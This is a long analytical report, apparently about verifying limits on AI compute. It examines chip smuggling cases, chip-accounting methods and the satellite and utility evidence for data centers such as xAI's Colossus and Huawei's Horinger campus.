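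C4ADS tried to trace the people who ultimately control Megaspeed and concluded that they may have ties to China. Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, which sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) also connects Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment.

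Such ties are weak evidence of smuggling. A company that rents chips to Chinese customers could easily have Chinese founders and lenders whether or not it also ships chips to China, so these ties are probably not much more common among companies that smuggle than among those that don't. Signs that a company could not use the chips it bought are stronger evidence. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data center where American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes.

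An audit of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips did not settle whether any had been smuggled. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes the audit, which Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the American government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

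A year after the audit, outsiders still could not tell whether tens of thousands of chips had gone missing. They had customs records, and Nvidia had visited the sites, but it had a commercial interest in what it found. Keyholders would need to send their own inspectors, or at least publish a count that others could check.

### Estimating the chips nobody saw

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an early attempt to estimate the whole trade, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. CNAS modeled smuggling through shell companies that re-export small batches and through cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of the purchase to China. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS warned that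 this data was probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI reached it by estimating the smuggled total in two ways.

| | Diversion estimate | Resale estimate |
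|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Alleged cases in indictments and press reports | Number of sellers in China and how much each sells |
| Main adjustment | Discount doubtful cases, then add undetected ones | Add chips that bypass these sellers |
| Median, in H100-equivalents | About 530,000 | About 700,000 |
| 90 percent range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

To estimate how many chips were diverted to China, Epoch AI listed alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled up the result, assuming that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent. No one has measured the actual detection rate. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

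The resale estimate extends CNAS's method. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It multiplied these by assumed sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller, with a higher ceiling for a few months in 2025. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Epoch AI combined the resale and diversion estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because some diversion cases have specific quantities.

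The documented cases equal 43 percent of the combined median:

282,000 ÷ 660,000 ≈ 0.43

The documented total is 43 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate, but this does not mean that outsiders catch 43 percent of smuggling. The total includes unproven allegations, and two of them, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 89 percent of it. Without Megaspeed's supposedly missing chips, the share falls to 26 percent of the median. The median also depends partly on the detection rate that Epoch AI assumed, so dividing by it cannot independently measure that rate. Across the estimate's 90 percent range, the documented share runs from 18 percent to 97 percent.

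The share also changes when past smuggling is discovered. In November 2026, Grunewald cited a report that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. Epoch AI's April list contained only about 157,000. It is unclear how many of the newly reported chips were already on that list, but if most were not, the documented total would more than double without any new smuggling.

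The figure counts chips that outsiders learned about years late, which is its most important limitation for early warning. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier deals, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept. That helps prosecutors, but the chips from those deals may already be running in China.

### The Super Micro servers

The largest prosecuted case shows how long that delay can be. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro, a California server maker, with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had them repacked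 in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

| Date | Event, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The scheme begins |
| Late 2024 | Super Micro's compliance team starts an audit |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million of servers go to China |
| August 2025 | The buyer shows the company's auditors dummy servers |
| December 2025 | The American Commerce Department inspects, and the buyer uses dummies again |
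| March 2026 | A grand jury indicts the three |

The indictment came 29 months after the scheme began and more than a year after the first audit. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) gives the start date, and Fortune (2026) gives the audit date.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders and put shipments on hold, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Two of the accused, a co-founder of the company and a manager in Taiwan, allegedly got the holds lifted. The manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make the buyer appear to have enough data center space.

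The dummies were thousands of non-working copies of the servers. Before the Commerce Department's visit, two of the people involved loosened serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the copies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the swap.

The false leases suggest a better test than counting boxes, which is to compare the power the servers would need with the capacity of the country's data centers. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company, citing people familiar with the matter. Quartz (2026) notes that American authorities have not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers had only a few hundred. An analyst with the sales figures could have made that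 comparison without a site visit.

One of the three accused, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the manager has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it.

Indictment dates can make detection look slower than it was. In another case, a buyer ordered servers in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The server maker thought it odd that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails, and in February 2024 the chip maker could not verify who would use the chips. The sale fell through within about four months of the order, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026.

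CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that an anonymous informant had also sent the Commerce Department screenshots of the buyer's emails in early 2024. By April the buyer was trying again on behalf of a second Thai company. Suppliers could stop such attempts sooner by sharing their suspicions quickly, though a smuggler who knows what aroused suspicion can change it next time.

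### Accounting for every chip

Investigators usually begin with a suspicious company or shipment. In chip accounting, analysts instead start with the number of chips that factories have made and subtract those they can trace to known owners. If both numbers are right, nobody can be hiding more than the remainder.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten based their rough limit of a million hidden chips on the rest. Counting chips this way can reveal a shortfall even when smugglers leave no tender or customs record, and no matter how well a state hides its buildings.

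But the remainder is only as accurate as the totals. A 1 percent error in the production figure would be about 200,000 chips, enough for two hidden data centers of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't show where it is. On paper, the Super Micro servers belonged to a company in Southeast Asia, and auditors visited a warehouse that appeared to contain them.

Dummy servers would be much harder to pass off as real ones if inspectors read an identifier from each chip instead of a sticker on its box. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by nacicankaya, explains that a manufacturer can burn an electronic chip ID into tiny fuses on the die during testing at the fab. The ID typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board with a standard adapter. Someone could corrupt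 the ID by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuitry. A dummy server without working chips would have no valid IDs to read.

TSMC very probably keeps a record of these IDs, but keyholders would need to trust that nobody had altered it. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. An insider working for smugglers or a government might also delete chips from the record.

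To guard against this, nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. A hash function turns any data into a short code, and changing the data even slightly produces a different code. TSMC would compute a code for each chip's ID, combine the codes in pairs, and compute a new code for each pair. It would repeat this until one code remained, then publish only that code, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree.

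If anyone later added, removed or changed a chip in the record, the final code would no longer match. TSMC could keep the IDs and its customers' orders secret until inspectors needed them. It could also prove that a particular chip was in the record without revealing the rest. For 20 million chips, this proof would need only about 25 codes, because each step up the tree halves the number of codes.

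TSMC could adopt the proposal at little cost before any agreement existed, and a fingerprint published before a dispute is more credible than one published during it. But the fingerprint would prove only that nobody had changed the record since publication. It would not show whether the record was complete to begin with, or where the chips went. For example, the TSMC-made dies that a teardown found in Huawei's AI chips would presumably have been in the record under Sophgo's name.

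Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip were tracked from the fab to its data center, the search for hidden chips could concentrate on those made before the agreement. A state could still have withheld some of those older chips. Keyholders would need to collect ownership records early, while companies still had them and had less reason to falsify them.

### Fabs with closed books and buyers with state help

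Chip accounting is most useful against smuggling and hidden stockpiles. It is least useful against a state that makes its own chips, because the method fails if a fab withholds its records. Without a reliable production total for SMIC or Huawei's partner fabs, outsiders cannot calculate how many chips are missing. They can estimate output from machines, materials and products on sale, but the error might be larger than the cluster they are looking for. TSMC's record would not help trace chips made at these fabs.

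Outsiders may also learn less about a state intelligence service than the smuggling record suggests. Commercial smugglers have to find customers, so they post listings and talk to strangers, some of whom are journalists. An intelligence service buying for one secret project does not need to advertise. It could also spread its orders among real companies with real data centers, so that the orders would pass the power test that OBON's purchases appear to fail.

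State involvement doesn't remove every trace, though. According to Grunewald, American officials suspect a senior Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy. If they are right, a company with a link to Chinese intelligence still imported billions of dollars of chips where customs services could see them. Loans can leave records too. Chinese financing filings appear to show that the AI company Moonshot rented banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

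American enforcement was also weak, so past results may understate what a serious effort could find. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls had about $55 million a year for enforcement. American authorities had also largely left unusual orders to suppliers' own compliance teams. Under an agreement, keyholders could spend more and require suppliers to report those orders.

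### When outsiders learned of each shipment

Smuggling has no single completion date, but 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of a large hidden data center, is a useful threshold. Epoch AI estimates that about 159,000 smuggled H100-equivalents arrived in 2024. Its quarterly estimates put the year's total above 100,000 by the end of September. Those chips were spread among many buyers, so perhaps no single buyer had a cluster that large.

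For the individual cases, completion means that a large shipment had reached China.

| Case | First trace | Confident identification | Completion | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling as a whole | July 2024 at the latest, in press reports | June 2025, in CNAS's study | About September 2024, at 100,000 H100-equivalents | None, about 9 months late |
| Super Micro servers | Late 2024, in the company's audit | March 2026 at the latest | Mid-May 2025 at the latest | None, up to 10 months late |
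| Megaspeed's imports | 2023, in customs data | Not confirmed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Failed order for a Thai company | January 2024, when the server maker raised questions | March 2026 at the latest | Never | The sale failed before delivery |

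## xAI's Memphis data center: power draw and heat

A state that has smuggled or made AI chips still has to house, power and cool them. Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, shows how quickly a builder can do this in an existing building. xAI announced the project, so nobody had to discover it, but residents, lawyers and satellite analysts then watched the site closely. Their records show what a similar project would expose even if it were unannounced.

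### From an empty factory to 100,000 chips

Phoenix Investors, a firm that renovates old factories, bought a disused Electrolux appliance plant in December 2023. CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center* gives the price as $35 million and the floor area as 785,000 square feet (about 73,000 square meters). Nothing suggested a link to AI when *Former Electrolux plant bought by Milwaukee group* (Surrett, 2023) reported the sale. xAI had leased the building by March 2024, according to CoStar's *Home to One of the World's Largest Supercomputers*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, when a new road appeared on the site.

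Local business leaders announced the project on June 5 but would not say where it was, citing "global security concerns". NPR (2024) reports that the mayor and the utilities already knew, while some city council members found out only the night before or that day. But in July the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), marked the site's substations on a satellite image for the council.

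Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 25,000 Nvidia H100s running by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, then 200,000 chips by February 2025. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the first stage took 122 days, though outsiders had told the company to expect 24 months. Because xAI reused a factory, it didn't have to build the foundations and shell, the stages that are easiest to see in satellite images. An analyst who assumed a normal construction schedule would have expected the data center to start running more than a year later than it did.

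### From chips to megawatts

Outsiders can estimate a data center's power draw from its number of chips. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s, along with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Network switches and storage add a little more, and Epoch AI's figures for Colossus work out to 1.39 kilowatts per H100 for all computing equipment. The building also needs power for cooling and loses some when converting electricity to lower voltages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts total facility power at typically about 1.3 times that of the computing equipment.

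| Step | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 100,000 × 0.7 kW | 70 MW |
| Servers | 12,500 × 10.2 kW | 128 MW |
| All computing equipment | 100,000 × 1.39 kW | 139 MW |
| Whole facility | 139 MW × 1.3 | 181 MW |

The last figure is a peak for a typical design. MLGW planned for 150 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware cites an expert estimate of 155 megawatts for 100,000 chips, so Colossus may have had lower overheads than most.

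The electricity supply in August 2024 was even smaller. MLGW could deliver up to 50 megawatts, and the gas turbines that outsiders had counted could add about 100. That would have been barely enough to run 100,000 H100s at full load, with little left for cooling. xAI may have brought in more turbines by September, or it may have installed all its chips before it could run them all at once.

Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that xAI's second Memphis data center has 946 megawatts of computing equipment for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Including overheads, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 11 megawatts there, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10. The same capacity in actual H100s would draw about 18 megawatts. A state using old smuggled chips, or less efficient domestic ones, would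 therefore be easier to detect at the same computing capacity.

### Turbines came before substations

A large data center usually takes its power from a high-voltage transmission line. A substation beside the site uses *transformers* to lower the voltage before cables carry the power indoors. In satellite images, the transformers look like large boxes, and an outdoor substation looks like a gray lot full of steel frames, often with pylons leading to it.

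The Electrolux plant already had a small substation, which supplied only 8 megawatts when Colossus started up in July 2024. According to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, new circuit breakers would raise the substation's capacity to 50 megawatts, but to reach 150, xAI needed a new substation, $1.7 million of work on a transmission line, and approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates most of the region's power.

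xAI did not wait for any of this. It rented gas turbines mounted on trailers, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* says the first mobile generators arrived in June 2024.

| Equipment | When it appeared | Compared with 100,000 chips in early September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile gas generators | June 2024 | 3 months before |
| Old substation, raised to 50 MW | About August 2024 | 1 month before |
| New substation, 142 MW | In use from May 1, 2025 | 8 months after |
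| Batteries, 150 MW | By May 2025 | Up to 8 months after |
| Another new substation, about 150 MW | Looked complete in September 2025, connected by February 2026 | 12 to 17 months after |

Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that the site still depended on temporary generators. An observer who relied on a big new substation as the sign of a working data center would have detected this one eight months late. But observers could have used the substations to anticipate expansion. Images from March 6, 2025, showed cables almost connected to the first new substation, eight weeks before it began supplying power.

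The batteries are Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container. They help power the site during outages and when the grid is short of power, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Observers who spot them learn little about the site's purpose because solar farms and utilities use the same units.

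### Counting turbines, and finding which ones were running

Residents noticed the turbines first. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that represents local groups, asked the county health department for the site's air permits. The department replied on August 1, 2024, that it had no applications. Later that month, SELC's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024) reported at least 18 turbines. SELC had counted them in satellite images from Planet Labs and identified the four largest from a photograph taken at the property line.

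| Date | Method | Turbines | Permitted at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Satellite images and ground photographs | At least 18 | 0 |
| March 2025 | Photographs from an aircraft | 35 | 0 |
| April 2025 | Thermal images from an aircraft | 33 giving off heat | 0 |
| October 2025 | Satellite images | 12 | 15 |

xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. When SELC published photographs of 35 that April, Memphis mayor Paul Young said only 15 were running and the rest were in storage. SELC then commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, cites a Guardian report that 33 of the turbines were giving off heat.

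A running turbine is easy to spot in a thermal image because most of the energy in its fuel becomes heat. According to SELC's letter, the larger model produces 16 megawatts of power and burns about 154 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, equal to 45 megawatts. The other 29 megawatts leave as heat, mostly in the exhaust. A thermal image shows only that a turbine was hot when the image was taken, not how much power it was producing, and xAI could have started some of the turbines after the mayor spoke.

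The power calculation also counts against the mayor's claim. Fifteen of the 16-megawatt turbines would have produced 240 megawatts, and the old substation could add at most 50, for a total of 290. Epoch AI's estimate for the computing equipment alone was 278 megawatts by then, or about 360 for the whole facility with typical overheads. Unless many of the chips were idle, xAI needed more than 15 turbines.

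Local officials defended the turbines mainly on legal grounds. A speaker on xAI's side, quoted by Willison, said temporary sources could operate for up to 364 days without a permit. The health department relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", according to the civil rights organization NAACP (2025), and in July 2025 the department approved 15 permanent turbines. xAI welcomed the decision and said its emissions controls would make the plant the cleanest of its kind in the country. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* says the company removed all the unpermitted turbines after the center gave notice that it would sue. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits.

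A similar dispute followed at Colossus 2, which xAI powers from a site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Thermal drone images in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, taken in late January 2026, show 15 unpermitted turbines running there. Mississippi's regulator replied that turbines on trailers were exempt under state law. That spring, groups suing xAI counted 33 turbines, the regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview found 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The counts differ partly because xAI was still adding turbines. Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* (2026) reports that xAI added 19 between late March and early May, and that the regulator didn't require notice of them.

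Images could show how many turbines there were, but not whether the rules covered them. An agreement on AI chips would need to specify in advance whether idle, temporary and backup equipment counts. Otherwise, a state could keep running its chips for months while it argued about definitions.

### Checking announcements against satellite images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of Colossus and of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with official statements about them. The Emirati company Khazna is building the 100-megawatt Ajman data center, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each.

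Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before shows the site's outline and the start of a road, which supports this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. The steel visible from above neared completion only around August. Khazna might have meant other steelwork, but according to the study, the statement was optimistic or timed for publicity.

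Khazna first said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. The images fit the later date much better.

At Colossus, the study estimated that a new substation could supply about 150 megawatts, based on its similar size to a neighboring substation whose planned capacity MLGW had published. MLGW's plans for the new substation gave the same figure. The study also describes an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts based on cooling equipment; the expected figure was 300.

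Its account of the turbines is less reliable. It says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and treats the other 20 as the violation. But the health department had no applications on file that August, and xAI did not apply until January 2025, and then for permanent turbines. An accurate turbine count is of limited use if the analyst compares it with the wrong official record.

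Khazna exaggerated its progress, whereas a state rebuilding in secret would hide it. The analyst also knew both addresses beforehand. According to the study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations aren't already known, because the buildings can be too generic. An image of Ajman from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards that nobody could have recognized as the start of a data center.

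### What a thermal satellite adds

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. Chips drawing 139 megawatts give off 139 megawatts of heat, which the cooling system has to release outdoors. Ordinary satellite images can show the cooling equipment, and thermal images can show that it is working.

In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with 3.5-meter resolution. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says such images can show when a data center starts up, which parts of it are active and which substation units are carrying power, often days or weeks before an official announcement. These are a vendor's claims, without published error rates. They are plausible for large equipment, but a standard shipping container is about 2.4 meters wide, narrower than one pixel. At Memphis, such a satellite would probably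 have shown hot rows of turbines, but not clearly enough to reliably count all 33.

Clouds block thermal infrared light. Cooling towers may also look cooler in thermal images than their heat output would suggest, because much of the heat leaves in water vapor. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all of Colossus's air-cooled chillers and was relying on cooling towers instead.

Coverage is a bigger limitation for anyone searching a whole country. SatVu says one scene covers 16 square kilometers, so a single survey of China would take about 600,000 scenes. Thermal satellites are more useful for checking sites already under suspicion.

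Generating power on site adds to the heat. The larger turbines at Memphis turn only about 35 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so a data center running entirely on them would release almost three times as much heat as one supplied by a distant power plant. The turbines also leave chemical traces. SELC cites a study of NASA data that found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. That change would be too small to identify a particular building in a city with many other sources of pollution.

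### What utilities know

A utility can learn of a large project before it draws any power. *Memphis Coalition Comments to TVA re Request to Serve xAI* (2024) says that 150 megawatts would make xAI the largest electricity customer of MLGW, the local utility. MLGW also knew how much water and gas the site would need. Meter readings could then show when the chips started running and how quickly the load grew.

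Estimates from grid data would still have badly undercounted the chips at Colossus. At 1.8 kilowatts per H100, the 50 megawatts available from the grid in late 2024 would run about 28,000 chips, but the building held 100,000. The gap was wider at Colossus 2. MLGW (2025) said in July 2025 that it was supplying about 0.5 megawatts there, enough for about 280 H100s. Three months later, the first cluster of 110,000 newer chips was running on power from Southaven.

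SemiAnalysis noticed that an August 2025 image showed 119 chillers on the site but no substation or turbines. Analysts therefore have to look for power plants and cables several kilometers away, and gas deliveries may be more informative than electricity bills.

### Telling a data center from a smelter, a fab or a mine

Several kinds of industry draw 100 megawatts or more around the clock, and the pattern of the load only partly separates them.

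| Site | Typical load | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| AI training cluster | High for weeks, with sudden dips when the chips pause together | Large cooling plant, few deliveries |
| Aluminum smelter | Very steady, since a long outage lets the metal solidify | Very long halls, shipments of ore and metal |
| Fab | Steady day and night | Gas tower, ultrapure water plant, chemical deliveries |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Steady, but often drops when power is expensive | Rows of fans or containers, few deliveries |

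Meta reported that power draw swung by tens of megawatts while it trained its Llama 3 models. An analyst would need readings every few seconds, rather than monthly bills, to see such swings, and batteries can smooth them out. At a data center that answers users' requests, demand instead rises and falls through the day.

A cryptocurrency mine would be the best cover for a secret AI data center. SatVu's example of a working data center is a Bitcoin mine in Texas, so a thermal image cannot identify AI chips by their heat. A drop in load at times of high demand would not prove that a site was a mine either, because MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) says xAI has also agreed to cut its use when the grid is under strain. Inspectors would probably have to go inside to tell a mine from an AI data center. Smelters and fabs are easier to rule out from their buildings and deliveries.

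Location can also help a state hide a large electrical load. Colossus shares its industrial park with a steel mill and a gas-fired power plant, so pylons and hot exhaust were not unusual there. Smaller clusters would not stand out in regional grid data.

### If the state owns the grid

Much of what outsiders learned about the Memphis data center came from sources that a secretive government could block. It could withhold meter readings, connection requests, gas contracts, property records and air permits. It could also ground private aircraft and drones, which supplied the clearest pictures of the turbines. The utility would not give a public presentation with the substations marked, and residents who complained about noise might not reach a journalist.

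The equipment would still be visible from space. A state could avoid much of the new construction by choosing a closed smelter, which might already have a grid connection for several hundred megawatts. The Electrolux plant had only a small supply, which is why xAI needed so many turbines. Even at an old smelter, the chips would need new cooling equipment, and a site that had been cold for years would become warm again. Analysts could list disused industrial sites with large grid connections and check them regularly with thermal satellites.

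It is uncertain how early this would have worked at Colossus. *The Factory That Changed Everything* says a dataset of public records detected the project on December 1, 2023, 187 days before the announcement. That date looks like hindsight, because the buyer was a property investor and the sale of an empty factory is weak evidence of a data center. The article also says xAI finished its new substation in August 2024, which conflicts with Fortune's report in January 2025. The new road in April 2024 is a safer choice for the first detectable sign.

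Without the announcement, the turbines might have raised suspicion by August 2024, when about 100 megawatts of generators stood beside a supposedly disused factory. Outsiders would then have had at most a few weeks of warning. All three identifications in the table came from the builders' own announcements, so the warning times are probably longer than a secret project would allow.

| Site | First trace | Confident identification | Completion | Warning time |
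|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 100,000 chips | April 24, 2024, new road | June 5, 2024 | Early September 2024 | About 3 months |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | February 28, 2025, land clearing | March 7, 2025 | About October 2025 | About 7 months |
| Ajman, first phase | May 2024, fenced yards | October 15, 2024 | Planned for December 2026 | About 2 years |

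## Huawei's Horinger data center: measuring a Chinese site from space

At Memphis, outsiders could draw on a utility's plans, air permit records and photographs from private aircraft. They have few such sources for data centers in China, but they can still learn a lot from satellite images and public documents. Cottier and Bye (2026) used both to study a Huawei campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They estimate that its AI buildings could power up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and that the chips already running there have about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the larger of xAI's Memphis data centers.

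Because Huawei did not hide the campus, the study tests how well outsiders can measure a Chinese data center but provides little evidence of whether they would notice a secret one.

### Finding the campus

Anyone looking for large data centers in China could start with regions the government has named. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) describes a 2021 plan for national computing hubs, some near big eastern cities and others in western regions with plenty of clean energy, including Inner Mongolia. Global Times' *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023), a photo story in state media, reported that the Horinger cluster had room for about 950,000 servers.

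Epoch AI usually starts from public leads too. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news, databases and social media posts. If a lead gives only a city or county, the analysts search images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there. They recognized the data centers because the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

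Analysts tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for cooling units on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. A Chinese substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, so the main clue is the cables coming out of it. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

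### Dating the construction

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites can date the early stages of construction, because their 10-meter pixels are fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the campus's page in Epoch AI's database, draws on seven high-resolution images.

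The images show that builders demolished villages to make room for the campus. They began clearing land in three zones (West, South and North) on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony.

| Date | What the images showed | Power of running equipment, as Epoch AI estimates |
|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete, Building 4 still missing some cooling towers | None |
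| June 11, 2025 | Fans turning on Building 1 | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above Building 1's cooling towers, a crane over Building 4 | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Fans turning on Building 4, cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| June 7, 2026 | Building 2 structurally complete, with construction equipment around it | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans turning on Building 5, Building 6 under construction | 170 MW |

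A still image can show that a fan is moving because satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart. A turning blade is in a slightly different place each time, so it appears as offset colored copies in the combined picture. Water vapor above a cooling tower is another good sign that a building is running, but its absence is only weak evidence that the building is idle, because the vapor may not be visible in warm, dry air.

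The start dates are the dates of the images, so each building may have started earlier. Building 1 could have begun running at any time in the 107 days between the image that showed it complete and the one that showed its fans turning. The equivalent gaps for Buildings 4 and 5 were 68 and 98 days. An observer could narrow these gaps by ordering images more often.

### From cooling units to megawatts

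A building can support only as much computing as its equipment can cool. Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analysts then calculate the building's IT power, meaning the electricity available to computing equipment:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

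The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

The model performed best on a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

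Most sites have no such permit to check against. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, because operators can run the same unit in different conditions. In practice, Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That may be optimistic, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data it uses to measure the errors.

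Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. The model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

At Horinger, the three-story buildings look nearly identical in all three zones, but those in the North zone have much less cooling. One had three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed there for at least six months, so the builders were probably not still installing cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling.

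Two buildings in the West zone and two in the South had dense cooling. The model gave 286 megawatts of IT power for the four combined. If this estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the total is between about 204 and 400 megawatts.

### From megawatts to chips

The buildings could support 286 megawatts if they were full and running. Epoch AI multiplies that figure by about 0.76, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. It also leaves out Building 2, which it doesn't expect to start until December 2026. Those two steps reduce the estimate to 170 megawatts.

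Satellite images don't show which chips use that power, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei fills each new building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. Under that assumption, Building 1 holds mostly Ascend 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and the other two running buildings hold only 910Cs. Dividing the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. The study's figures work out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

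The final step uses Huawei's disclosures about the 910C, which put its performance at about 0.76 of an H100's. (The match with the share of racks in use is a coincidence.) The comparison is based on peak 8-bit operations per second, so it does not show how well the chips would perform in a training run.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity of four buildings | Cooling model | 286 MW | Usually within a factor of 1.4 |
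| Racks in use | 286 × about 0.76 | 216 MW | The rate is an average for the whole area |
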